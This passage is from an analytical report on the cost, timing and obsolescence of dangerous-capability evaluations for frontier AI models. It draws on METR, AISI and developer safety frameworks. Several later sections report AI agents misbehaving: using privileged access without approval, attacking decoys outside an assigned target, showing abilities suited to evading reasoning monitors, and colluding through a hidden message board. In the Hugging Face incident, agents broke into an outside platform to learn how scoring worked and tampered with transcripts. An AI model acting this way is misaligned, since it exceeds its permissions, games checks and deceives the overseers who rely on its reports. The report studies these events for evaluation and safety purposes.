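| GAIA | Carries out 165 general assistance tasks | Median $140, maximum $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

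Even PaperBench, the most expensive of the five, costs little by a large company's standards, but a single pass gives a noisy result. Running everything in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project eight times would cost $320,000 instead of $40,000. Developers may also want results throughout a model's development. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a pass costing a few hundred dollars becomes expensive when repeated dozens of times.

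Evaluators can save money by dropping tasks that do little to distinguish between models. A task that every model passes or every model fails can't help rank them. Ndzomga measures a task's usefulness as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent solves it. This is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve and 0.09 for one that a tenth solve. Keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of agents had solved in the past cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and barely changed the rankings.

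Small sets of tasks are less useful for safety tests. Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on its absolute score, and Ndzomga found that small sets predict absolute scores much less reliably than rankings, especially when agents use unfamiliar scaffolding. The method also drops the tasks that hardly any earlier model could do, which are the most likely to reveal a new and dangerous ability.

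*EarlyEval* predicts from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the outcome seems clear. This preserved the scores and rankings of the agents in the study while using far fewer tokens. But a predictor trained on older models might stop a new model's run too early if the new model is better at recovering from mistakes. AISI's open-source tool optstop looks more suitable for safety work, because it keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

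### Longer tasks and larger token budgets

Developers usually charge for each token that a model reads or writes, so longer tasks cost more. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the price of a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's cyber ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. AISI ran each model ten times, so testing either Opus model on one range would cost about $850.

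AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how quickly the bill rises with the length of the task. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for work that takes weeks. The relationship is roughly:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. At the Opus price above, a run of one billion tokens would cost $850. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $425,000 if each attempt took one billion tokens, compared with $4,250 if each took ten million.

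Evaluators can save money by stopping runs sooner, but they may then miss the abilities they are looking for. The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulation of an attack on a weakly defended network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by how long a human would need, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so an evaluator using the smaller budget would have underestimated the models about sevenfold.

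However, a larger budget doesn't always reveal more. AISI found that models' scores on HealthBench, a medical test, stopped rising within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% right, and another that cost $171 got 42%.

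AISI looks for a "minimum informative budget". Evaluators raise the budget and check whether the model can complete harder tasks than before. If it can't, a larger budget would probably add little. If the model is still improving when the evaluators run out of money, the published result should make that clear.

### Testing compared with training

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. Running one model eight times through the nine benchmarks of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project would cost about $36,000, less than 0.1% of the cost of training.

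A full programme of safety tests costs more because it also requires experts, new tasks and larger token budgets. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Even a $2 million programme for a single model would be only 2% to 4% of the training cost. A frontier developer can afford that, so lack of money is a poor excuse for weak tests. Time and qualified staff are more likely to be scarce.

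Independent evaluators and small developers have far smaller budgets. A single run on the GAIA benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel allowance. For some small scientific models, testing takes more compute than training. The Well, for example, is a collection of 16 scientific datasets that researchers use to compare model designs. Training one model takes 12 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, but evaluating a new design on the whole collection takes 80 such training runs, or 960 hours. Requiring the same tests for every model would therefore burden some developers much more than others.

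Cottier also gives a reason to pay for expensive tests early. The price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so an attack that costs $1,000 in model usage this year might cost about $1 to $111 next year. An evaluator who skips the test now because it is expensive may not discover the capability until many people can afford to use it.

### Testing in two stages

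Heim and Koessler propose reserving expensive capability evaluations for the models most likely to need them. Their procedure starts with training compute, which is cheap to measure and known early. If a model is above a compute threshold, its developer notifies the regulator, runs capability evaluations and assesses the risks. The results of the evaluations then determine which safeguards the model needs.

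The developer may have to take some precautions as soon as its model crosses the compute threshold, such as protecting the model against theft. It should be able to drop them later if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should lead only to light and provisional duties, while a more accurate one can justify demanding and lasting ones. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and assesses it thoroughly only if it does.

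Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of them above a compute threshold, and a full evaluation costs $2 million per model. Testing only those five instead of all 100 would cut the total cost from $200 million to $10 million, but it would miss any dangerous model among the other 95.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are below the threshold. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, testing them all would cost an average of $2 billion for each dangerous one found. If one in 50 is dangerous, the average falls to $100 million, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. These figures assume that the tests never miss a dangerous model.

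A cheap screening test could reduce the problem. Screening all 95 models at $20,000 each would cost $1.9 million. If the test picked out five for a full evaluation, the total would be about $22 million, roughly a ninth of the cost of fully evaluating every model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Flash-HELM, a similar method for question-based tests, which runs cheap tests on all models and detailed tests only on the best performers. Regulators could screen for some dangers with ordinary benchmarks, since a model that is bad at programming is unlikely to be good at hacking.

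### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a filter in much this way. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. Its further duties are to:

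- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Developers don't have to follow the code, but if they do, the law presumes that they comply with these duties. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the code should base the required safeguards on evaluation results rather than on compute alone.

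A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does, after considering factors such as the model's training data and number of users. The Commission could therefore catch an efficient and dangerous model, but only if somebody notices the model first.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used for pretraining, because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This broader count looks like the better choice now that reinforcement learning accounts for so much of the improvement in models.

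The Commission can also change the threshold as technology advances, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Lowering it would account for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. But cheaper chips bring more small companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that held, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in late 2026. A $2 million evaluation would then add more than half to the cost of the model.

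### Small developers and efficient models

The main argument for a compute filter is that it spares small developers the cost of testing. The AI policy publication Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warned that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be a "death knell for many startups". Only the largest companies could afford the tests, so a rule meant to control powerful developers might protect them from competition. Most of the money would also be spent on testing models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

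As training methods improve, capable models can fall below the compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Over three years, that is four doublings, or a factor of 16. An ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 operations would then need only about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models shows that even leading developers can fall below a threshold set too high.

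Transformer anticipated part of this objection and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering questions. It also suggested extending the rules to any model as capable as those at the threshold, as versions of California's SB 1047 did, though it called this "a bit of a fudge". Applying such a rule requires measuring the capabilities of models below the threshold, which brings back part of the expense the filter was meant to avoid, though a screening test would keep that expense low.

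Small developers do not have to pay for all of this themselves. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Public institutes could do the same for efficient models below the threshold, and once an institute has built a benchmark, developers can use it at little cost. Every Eval Ever, a project that collects evaluation results in a shared format, could reduce costs further by letting evaluators build on each other's runs instead of paying to repeat them.

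## How quickly tests and results go out of date

Reusing tests and results saves money only while they still apply to the models people are using. A test goes out of date when models score close to the maximum on it, and a result does when someone gives the tested model better tools or further training. A threshold can go out of date even if the models don't change, because attackers and defences also change.

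### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it can no longer rank them. It also can't show that they are safe, because that would take a low score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Even a far more capable successor could gain at most two points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and a tenth of a point on ARC-AGI-3.

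Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. But the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

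Whether a test is saturated depends on the model being tested. A test that the best closed models have saturated can still be informative about an open model six months behind them.

A percentage score is a poor guide to how soon a test will become too easy to measure further progress. The top score might rise from 60% to 95% in three months or in three years, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. METR's time horizons put tasks on a common scale of difficulty, which makes a forecast possible.

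### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures time horizons, mainly using tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first hires professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

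An agent attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. METR chooses the agent's tools and scaffolding beforehand on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards, staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that it had enough tokens. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but with repairs and checks the work usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is:

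P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the model would succeed at about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be about one hour.

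A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

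The human times are a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating these times as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

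### The findings of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that evaluators can check. According to METR (2026), the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was around seven months.

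Horizons from different sets of tasks are hard to compare. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, measured in February on METR's previous suite. An increase from 12 hours to 27 by November would be little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas the reported pace would have raised the horizon to about 68 hours. The difference is probably because the new tasks are harder for their length and the February figure was very uncertain.

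Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite was nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR could therefore hardly have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a much later model.

Models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests of judgement may therefore last longer than tests of coding, but evaluators will still have to design replacements for saturated tests largely by themselves.

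Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it studied whether progress has sped up. The three measures that accelerated mostly involve programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks. This difference matters less for some dangerous abilities than for ordinary jobs. Breaking into a program, for example, is fairly self-contained and has an obvious sign of success.

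### The useful life of a test

A doubling time makes it possible to estimate how long a test will last. Let H be the best model's horizon today, d the doubling time, and T the length of the hardest tasks in the test. After m months, the horizon will be H × 2^(m/d). It reaches T when 2^(m/d) = T/H. Taking logarithms gives:

useful life = d × log2(T/H)

A test's headroom is T/H, the ratio of the length of its hardest tasks to the current horizon. If the ratio is eight, the horizon has to double three times to reach the hardest tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the test will last 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months. The table compares that pace with the older one.

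| Hardest tasks compared with current horizon | Life if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Life if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times as long | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| 8 times as long | 21 months | 10.8 months |
| 16 times as long | 28 months | 14.4 months |

Making the tasks longer requires much more work and keeps the test useful for only a little longer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, if everyone succeeds. Tasks twice as long would require 6,400 hours but extend the test's life by only 3.6 months.

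The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but it may not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 9.8 months instead of 10.8.

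The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step for a model. Fithian (2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time humans needed. The best models have long since passed 30 minutes, but if difficulty also barely rose across a range of very long tasks, models would reach the top of a test sooner than expected.

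Another assumption, that the test stays informative until the horizon reaches its hardest tasks, is optimistic, because suites usually have few long tasks and stop being informative sooner. Most of the tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026 METR added more long tasks, partly to avoid saturation, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

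METR's January suite allows a rough check of the formula. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. On 8 May 2026, METR warned that the suite was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. With headroom of 16/5, the formula gives a useful life of six months from the release of Opus 4.5, until late May, shortly after the warning. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimate of the doubling time draws on the same period. METR also released the suite more than two months after Opus 4.5, so it was in reliable use for little more than three months.

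### The UK's cyber ranges in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges became outdated even more abruptly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the hardest of them, Zero Energy, but on 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in every completed run.

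AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe what the public products would do. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. However, the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the models had no human help. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, its true success rate under these conditions is 78% or more, because a model with a lower rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

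AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) also says the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. AISI's surprise suggests that expert judgement is a poor guide to how long a test will last, even when the experts built the test.

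A cyber range is a single long task, so it can go from too hard to too easy from one model to the next. OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate success rate as a warning. A suite with tasks of many lengths would have shown the ability growing. Evaluators can see similar growth on a range by recording how far each failed attempt got.

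Zero Energy still has some uses. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and if one fails, that will show that the ability has not spread to its developer. Models that all succeed can still differ in time and cost, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did. AISI could also make the range harder and more realistic by correcting the setup error and adding active defenders.

### Improvements after testing

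An evaluation measures a model together with the tools, prompts and token budget it had at the time. People keep improving all of these after release. Citing two 2023 papers, Heim and Koessler reported that post-training improvements can bring gains equivalent to using up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. They also reported that the compute used for training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months and a 20-fold increase about 26. A model with the best improvements could therefore perform like one trained one to two years later by the same methods.

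The estimate is old and doesn't measure the error in a modern evaluation. Developers now do much of this work before release, and careful evaluators include good tools and prompts in their tests. Their results go out of date only because of improvements that come later or that the evaluators missed.

In more recent hacking tests by AISI, the best models could usually complete tasks about seven times as long when they had a larger token budget. That is 2.8 doublings in task length, which would take about ten months at the pace METR measured. An attacker who can afford the larger budget gets that gain immediately, using a model that evaluators may already have judged safe on the smaller budget.

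Evaluators can allow for later gains by requiring a safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold between rounds of tests. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A margin is even harder to measure once a test is saturated, because the score no longer shows how far a model is from the threshold.

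How a developer can respond to an outdated result depends on whether the model is closed or open. If a new tool makes a closed model more dangerous, its developer can test it again and tighten its safeguards for all users. Anyone can retest an open model, but its developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Evaluators of open models therefore need to look further ahead and account for fine-tuning that nobody has done yet.

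### How often developers test again

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. This was reasonable at the time, but six months now covers much more progress. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold in six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows that much in three months and about 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic would have to return to a three-month interval to allow no more progress between tests than it did in 2024.

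Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the abilities of its models, how those abilities could lead to harm, and the safeguards in place. The schedule ensures that models already in use are reviewed again, but a typical reader will be using a report that is weeks or months old. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its rules for updates about individual models between reports.

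Other developers tied their early rules for testing to computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Unlike a fixed schedule, a trigger based on compute makes tests more frequent when training speeds up. But if developers calculate effective compute from loss, they will miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning, so Google DeepMind's additional rule for fine-tuning was a sensible precaution.

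Outside evaluators can't fill all the gaps. METR measures notable models when it has the capacity and does not promise complete coverage. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

### When judgement replaces a score

Frequent testing helps only if the tests can still produce clear results. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The company had reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5, and for Opus 4.6 it relied on assessments that it found too subjective.

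Anthropic had already prepared for this. When it released Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Such a report examines what could go wrong if a model pursued harmful goals and how the company would prevent it. The safety case then no longer depends entirely on showing that the model lacks the ability. This is a good response to a test that has worn out, although a reader can check a score more easily than an argument about safeguards. (In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a later threshold, for AI-accelerated research.)

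### Thresholds that need to move

A capability threshold depends on assumptions about the world outside the model. Suppose a developer accepts up to $10 million a year of added harm from some kind of cyberattack. Using the earlier risk model, the largest acceptable increase in attackers' chance of success is:

acceptable increase = accepted harm / (attempts × damage per success)

In an invented example with 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the limit is one percentage point. If cheap AI agents raise the number of attempts to 300, the limit falls to a third of a point, and a model that used to be acceptable becomes too capable. If instead victims improve their backups and the damage falls to $2 million, the limit rises to five points. Both kinds of change are happening. Constantin reports that AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn of 2026 and that, after the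 Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Companies also change thresholds because the original wording turns out to be inadequate. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Readers were unsure whether the new version's reference to AI doubling the rate of progress meant AI capabilities as a whole or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely. Each of these changes could alter which models need stronger safeguards, though none was a response to a particular attack.

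### Whether "medium" is still right

Heim and Koessler's "medium" rating for how often updates are needed is still defensible for capability thresholds. Anthropic has changed the substance or definition of its thresholds at least four times since the start of 2025, but a threshold for help with a biological weapon can keep its basic meaning for years. Sudden changes in attacks or defences could require faster revisions.

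The rating for the tests should now be "high". METR introduced its time-horizon suite in March 2025, expanded it in January 2026 and added harder tasks by November, so each version lasted about ten months. AISI spent five months building a range that the first GPT-6 model solved every time. Regulators could reasonably write a capability threshold into a rule that they review every year or two, but any particular test named in that rule will probably have stopped working by the first review.

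## When in a model's development the tests are run

A test is of little use if its result arrives after the decision it should have informed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published policies on dangerous abilities. These policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Developers can also forecast a model's abilities before training starts. Earlier tests leave more time to act on the results, but the model they examine is less like the product that people will use.

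| Stage | What evaluators can learn | What the developer can still change | How the final product may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | A rough range of likely abilities | Everything, including whether to build the model | No model exists yet |
| Snapshot during training | Abilities so far, and how fast they are growing | The rest of the training, and security around it | Further training adds abilities and refusals |
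| Finished model before internal use | Nearly full abilities, and behaviour on the company's own work | Which staff may use it, and with what access | Filters and some safety training may be missing |
| Version meant for release | Abilities, and the strength of the protections | Safeguards, customers and release date | Users add their own tools and prompts |
| After release | Real use and misuse | Safeguards and access for a closed model, very little for an open one | The developer keeps changing the product |

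### Forecasts before training

Scaling laws let developers predict the loss of a planned training run from smaller ones, but predicting a dangerous ability is much harder. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A forecaster who expects the model to be 95% reliable at each step will predict success in 0.95^20, or 36%, of attempts. If the true reliability is 98%, the model will succeed 67% of the time, and if it is 90%, only 12%. A small error about the steps becomes a large error about the attack. (The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent.)

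Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Experts greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, while AISI expected its hardest cyber range to last much longer than it did. Forecasters also have to guess which tools and training methods developers will invent.

Small experiments can give better evidence than a forecast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in August 2026 the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. A safeguard that fails on a small run will probably fail on a large one, but success on a small run is weaker evidence, because the larger model may be able to do things the smaller one couldn't.

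Forecasts still help evaluators prepare. AISI's range took five months to build, so evaluators who wait for a new model before designing a test may not finish before the model is released.

### Snapshots during training

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a model still in training. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains that under OpenAI's first framework, the company planned to fine-tune each snapshot for dangerous abilities and then test it with and without safeguards. Fine-tuning matters because a half-trained model may have relevant knowledge but be bad at following instructions or using tools.

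If the snapshots tested are too far apart, evaluators can miss an ability while it is developing. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. That is about 2.3 doublings, so a developer that tests at every doubling, as OpenAI planned to, will test at least twice while such an ability emerges. A developer that tests at every sixfold increase, as Google DeepMind once aimed to, might test only just before and just after the ability emerges.

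Scheduling tests by compute works less well when models improve for other reasons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that reasoning models can improve without a major new training run. The company responded by building automated tests that it can repeat often, while keeping slower, expert-led investigations.

An early result can be useful even if it is imprecise. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas the previous rule had covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers, which is modest if the alternative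 is to leave a dangerous model unmonitored until the final tests.

A reassuring result from a snapshot is less useful, because later training may add the missing ability. Later training can also change scores without changing ability. Suppose a snapshot answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses none. Safety training then makes the model refuse 20 questions, 10 of which it could have answered correctly. Its score falls to 40%, or rises to 60% if evaluators count refusals as correct. OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some of Astra's reported biology scores mostly to this kind of safety training. Evaluators who compare a snapshot with the finished model therefore need versions of both that don't refuse.

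### Tests before a company uses its own model

Internal deployment begins when a company's staff start to use a model, often to write code or do research. The staff are unlikely to want help with a biological weapon, but the model may have access to valuable code and computers. Propensity, or what the model tends to do, therefore matters more at this stage than in tests for misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For Astra, OpenAI added "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test the model's behaviour and must be run before internal use. It then restricted access for an initial period before making Astra widely available to staff as a coding agent.

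OpenAI also tried to forecast how Astra would behave in internal use. It ran the model on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and looked for misaligned behaviour in the records. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than a task needed. OpenAI considers the simulation more informative about internal use than about use by customers, whose work is different.

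GPT-5.6 Sol was a low standard to beat. In a separate test, OpenAI placed decoys outside the assigned target of very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI warns that avoiding two decoys is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other situations.

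### How long testers have had before release

A developer's staff can test a model throughout its training, but outside testers often see it only near the end. METR was short of time when it tested o3 in 2025, and AISI had a similar problem with Astra. OpenAI reports in the system card that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" to examine how easily people could monitor the model, which made the analysis less thorough.

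AISI completed four tests that did not require Astra to act as an agent. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring. But AISI couldn't complete its agentic tests, so it did not establish whether Astra would evade a monitor in practice.

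When time is short, testers are more likely to finish quick tests than long ones that resemble the feared behaviour more closely. A tester with a month could probably measure a model's time horizon but could not run an eight-week laboratory trial. Embedded evaluators may have more time, because they can start before a release candidate exists.

The version that outsiders test may also work differently from the product. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of long simulated cyberattacks lacked summaries of the model's reasoning. AISI had intended to use these summaries for monitoring, and warned that missing summaries could also undermine monitoring of deployed products.

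### What people find after release

The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the argument that no small team can bring out a model's abilities and risks as fully as the internet will. Millions of users try more prompts and combinations of tools than any evaluator can. Release is therefore a very informative test, but it is also the most dangerous time to discover a serious ability. This is especially true of an open model, because its developer can't recall it.

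Developers can reduce that danger by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice an obvious fault but not misuse by criminals, who may need weeks to build a new model into their tools.

Test results and products can both change after a model's release. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test because the original run had been misconfigured. A week later, it added safety information about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Although they use the same model, agents that work continuously can pose different risks from a chatbot that only responds to questions.

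### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an evaluation caused harm before anyone could use its result. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model, on the ExploitGym hacking challenges. Some of the agents left their assigned tasks and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than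 to steal answers.

Faults in the evaluation contributed to the incident. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Evaluators normally check that tasks are solvable to keep scores accurate, but here the check would also have been a safety measure. Agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The alterations they saw were small, but evaluators can't assume that a transcript is accurate when the model may be able to tamper with it.

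Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received about $400,000 in free model usage. They had around 1,300 transcripts, far too much material to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, so their figures are approximate. They did not examine related incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

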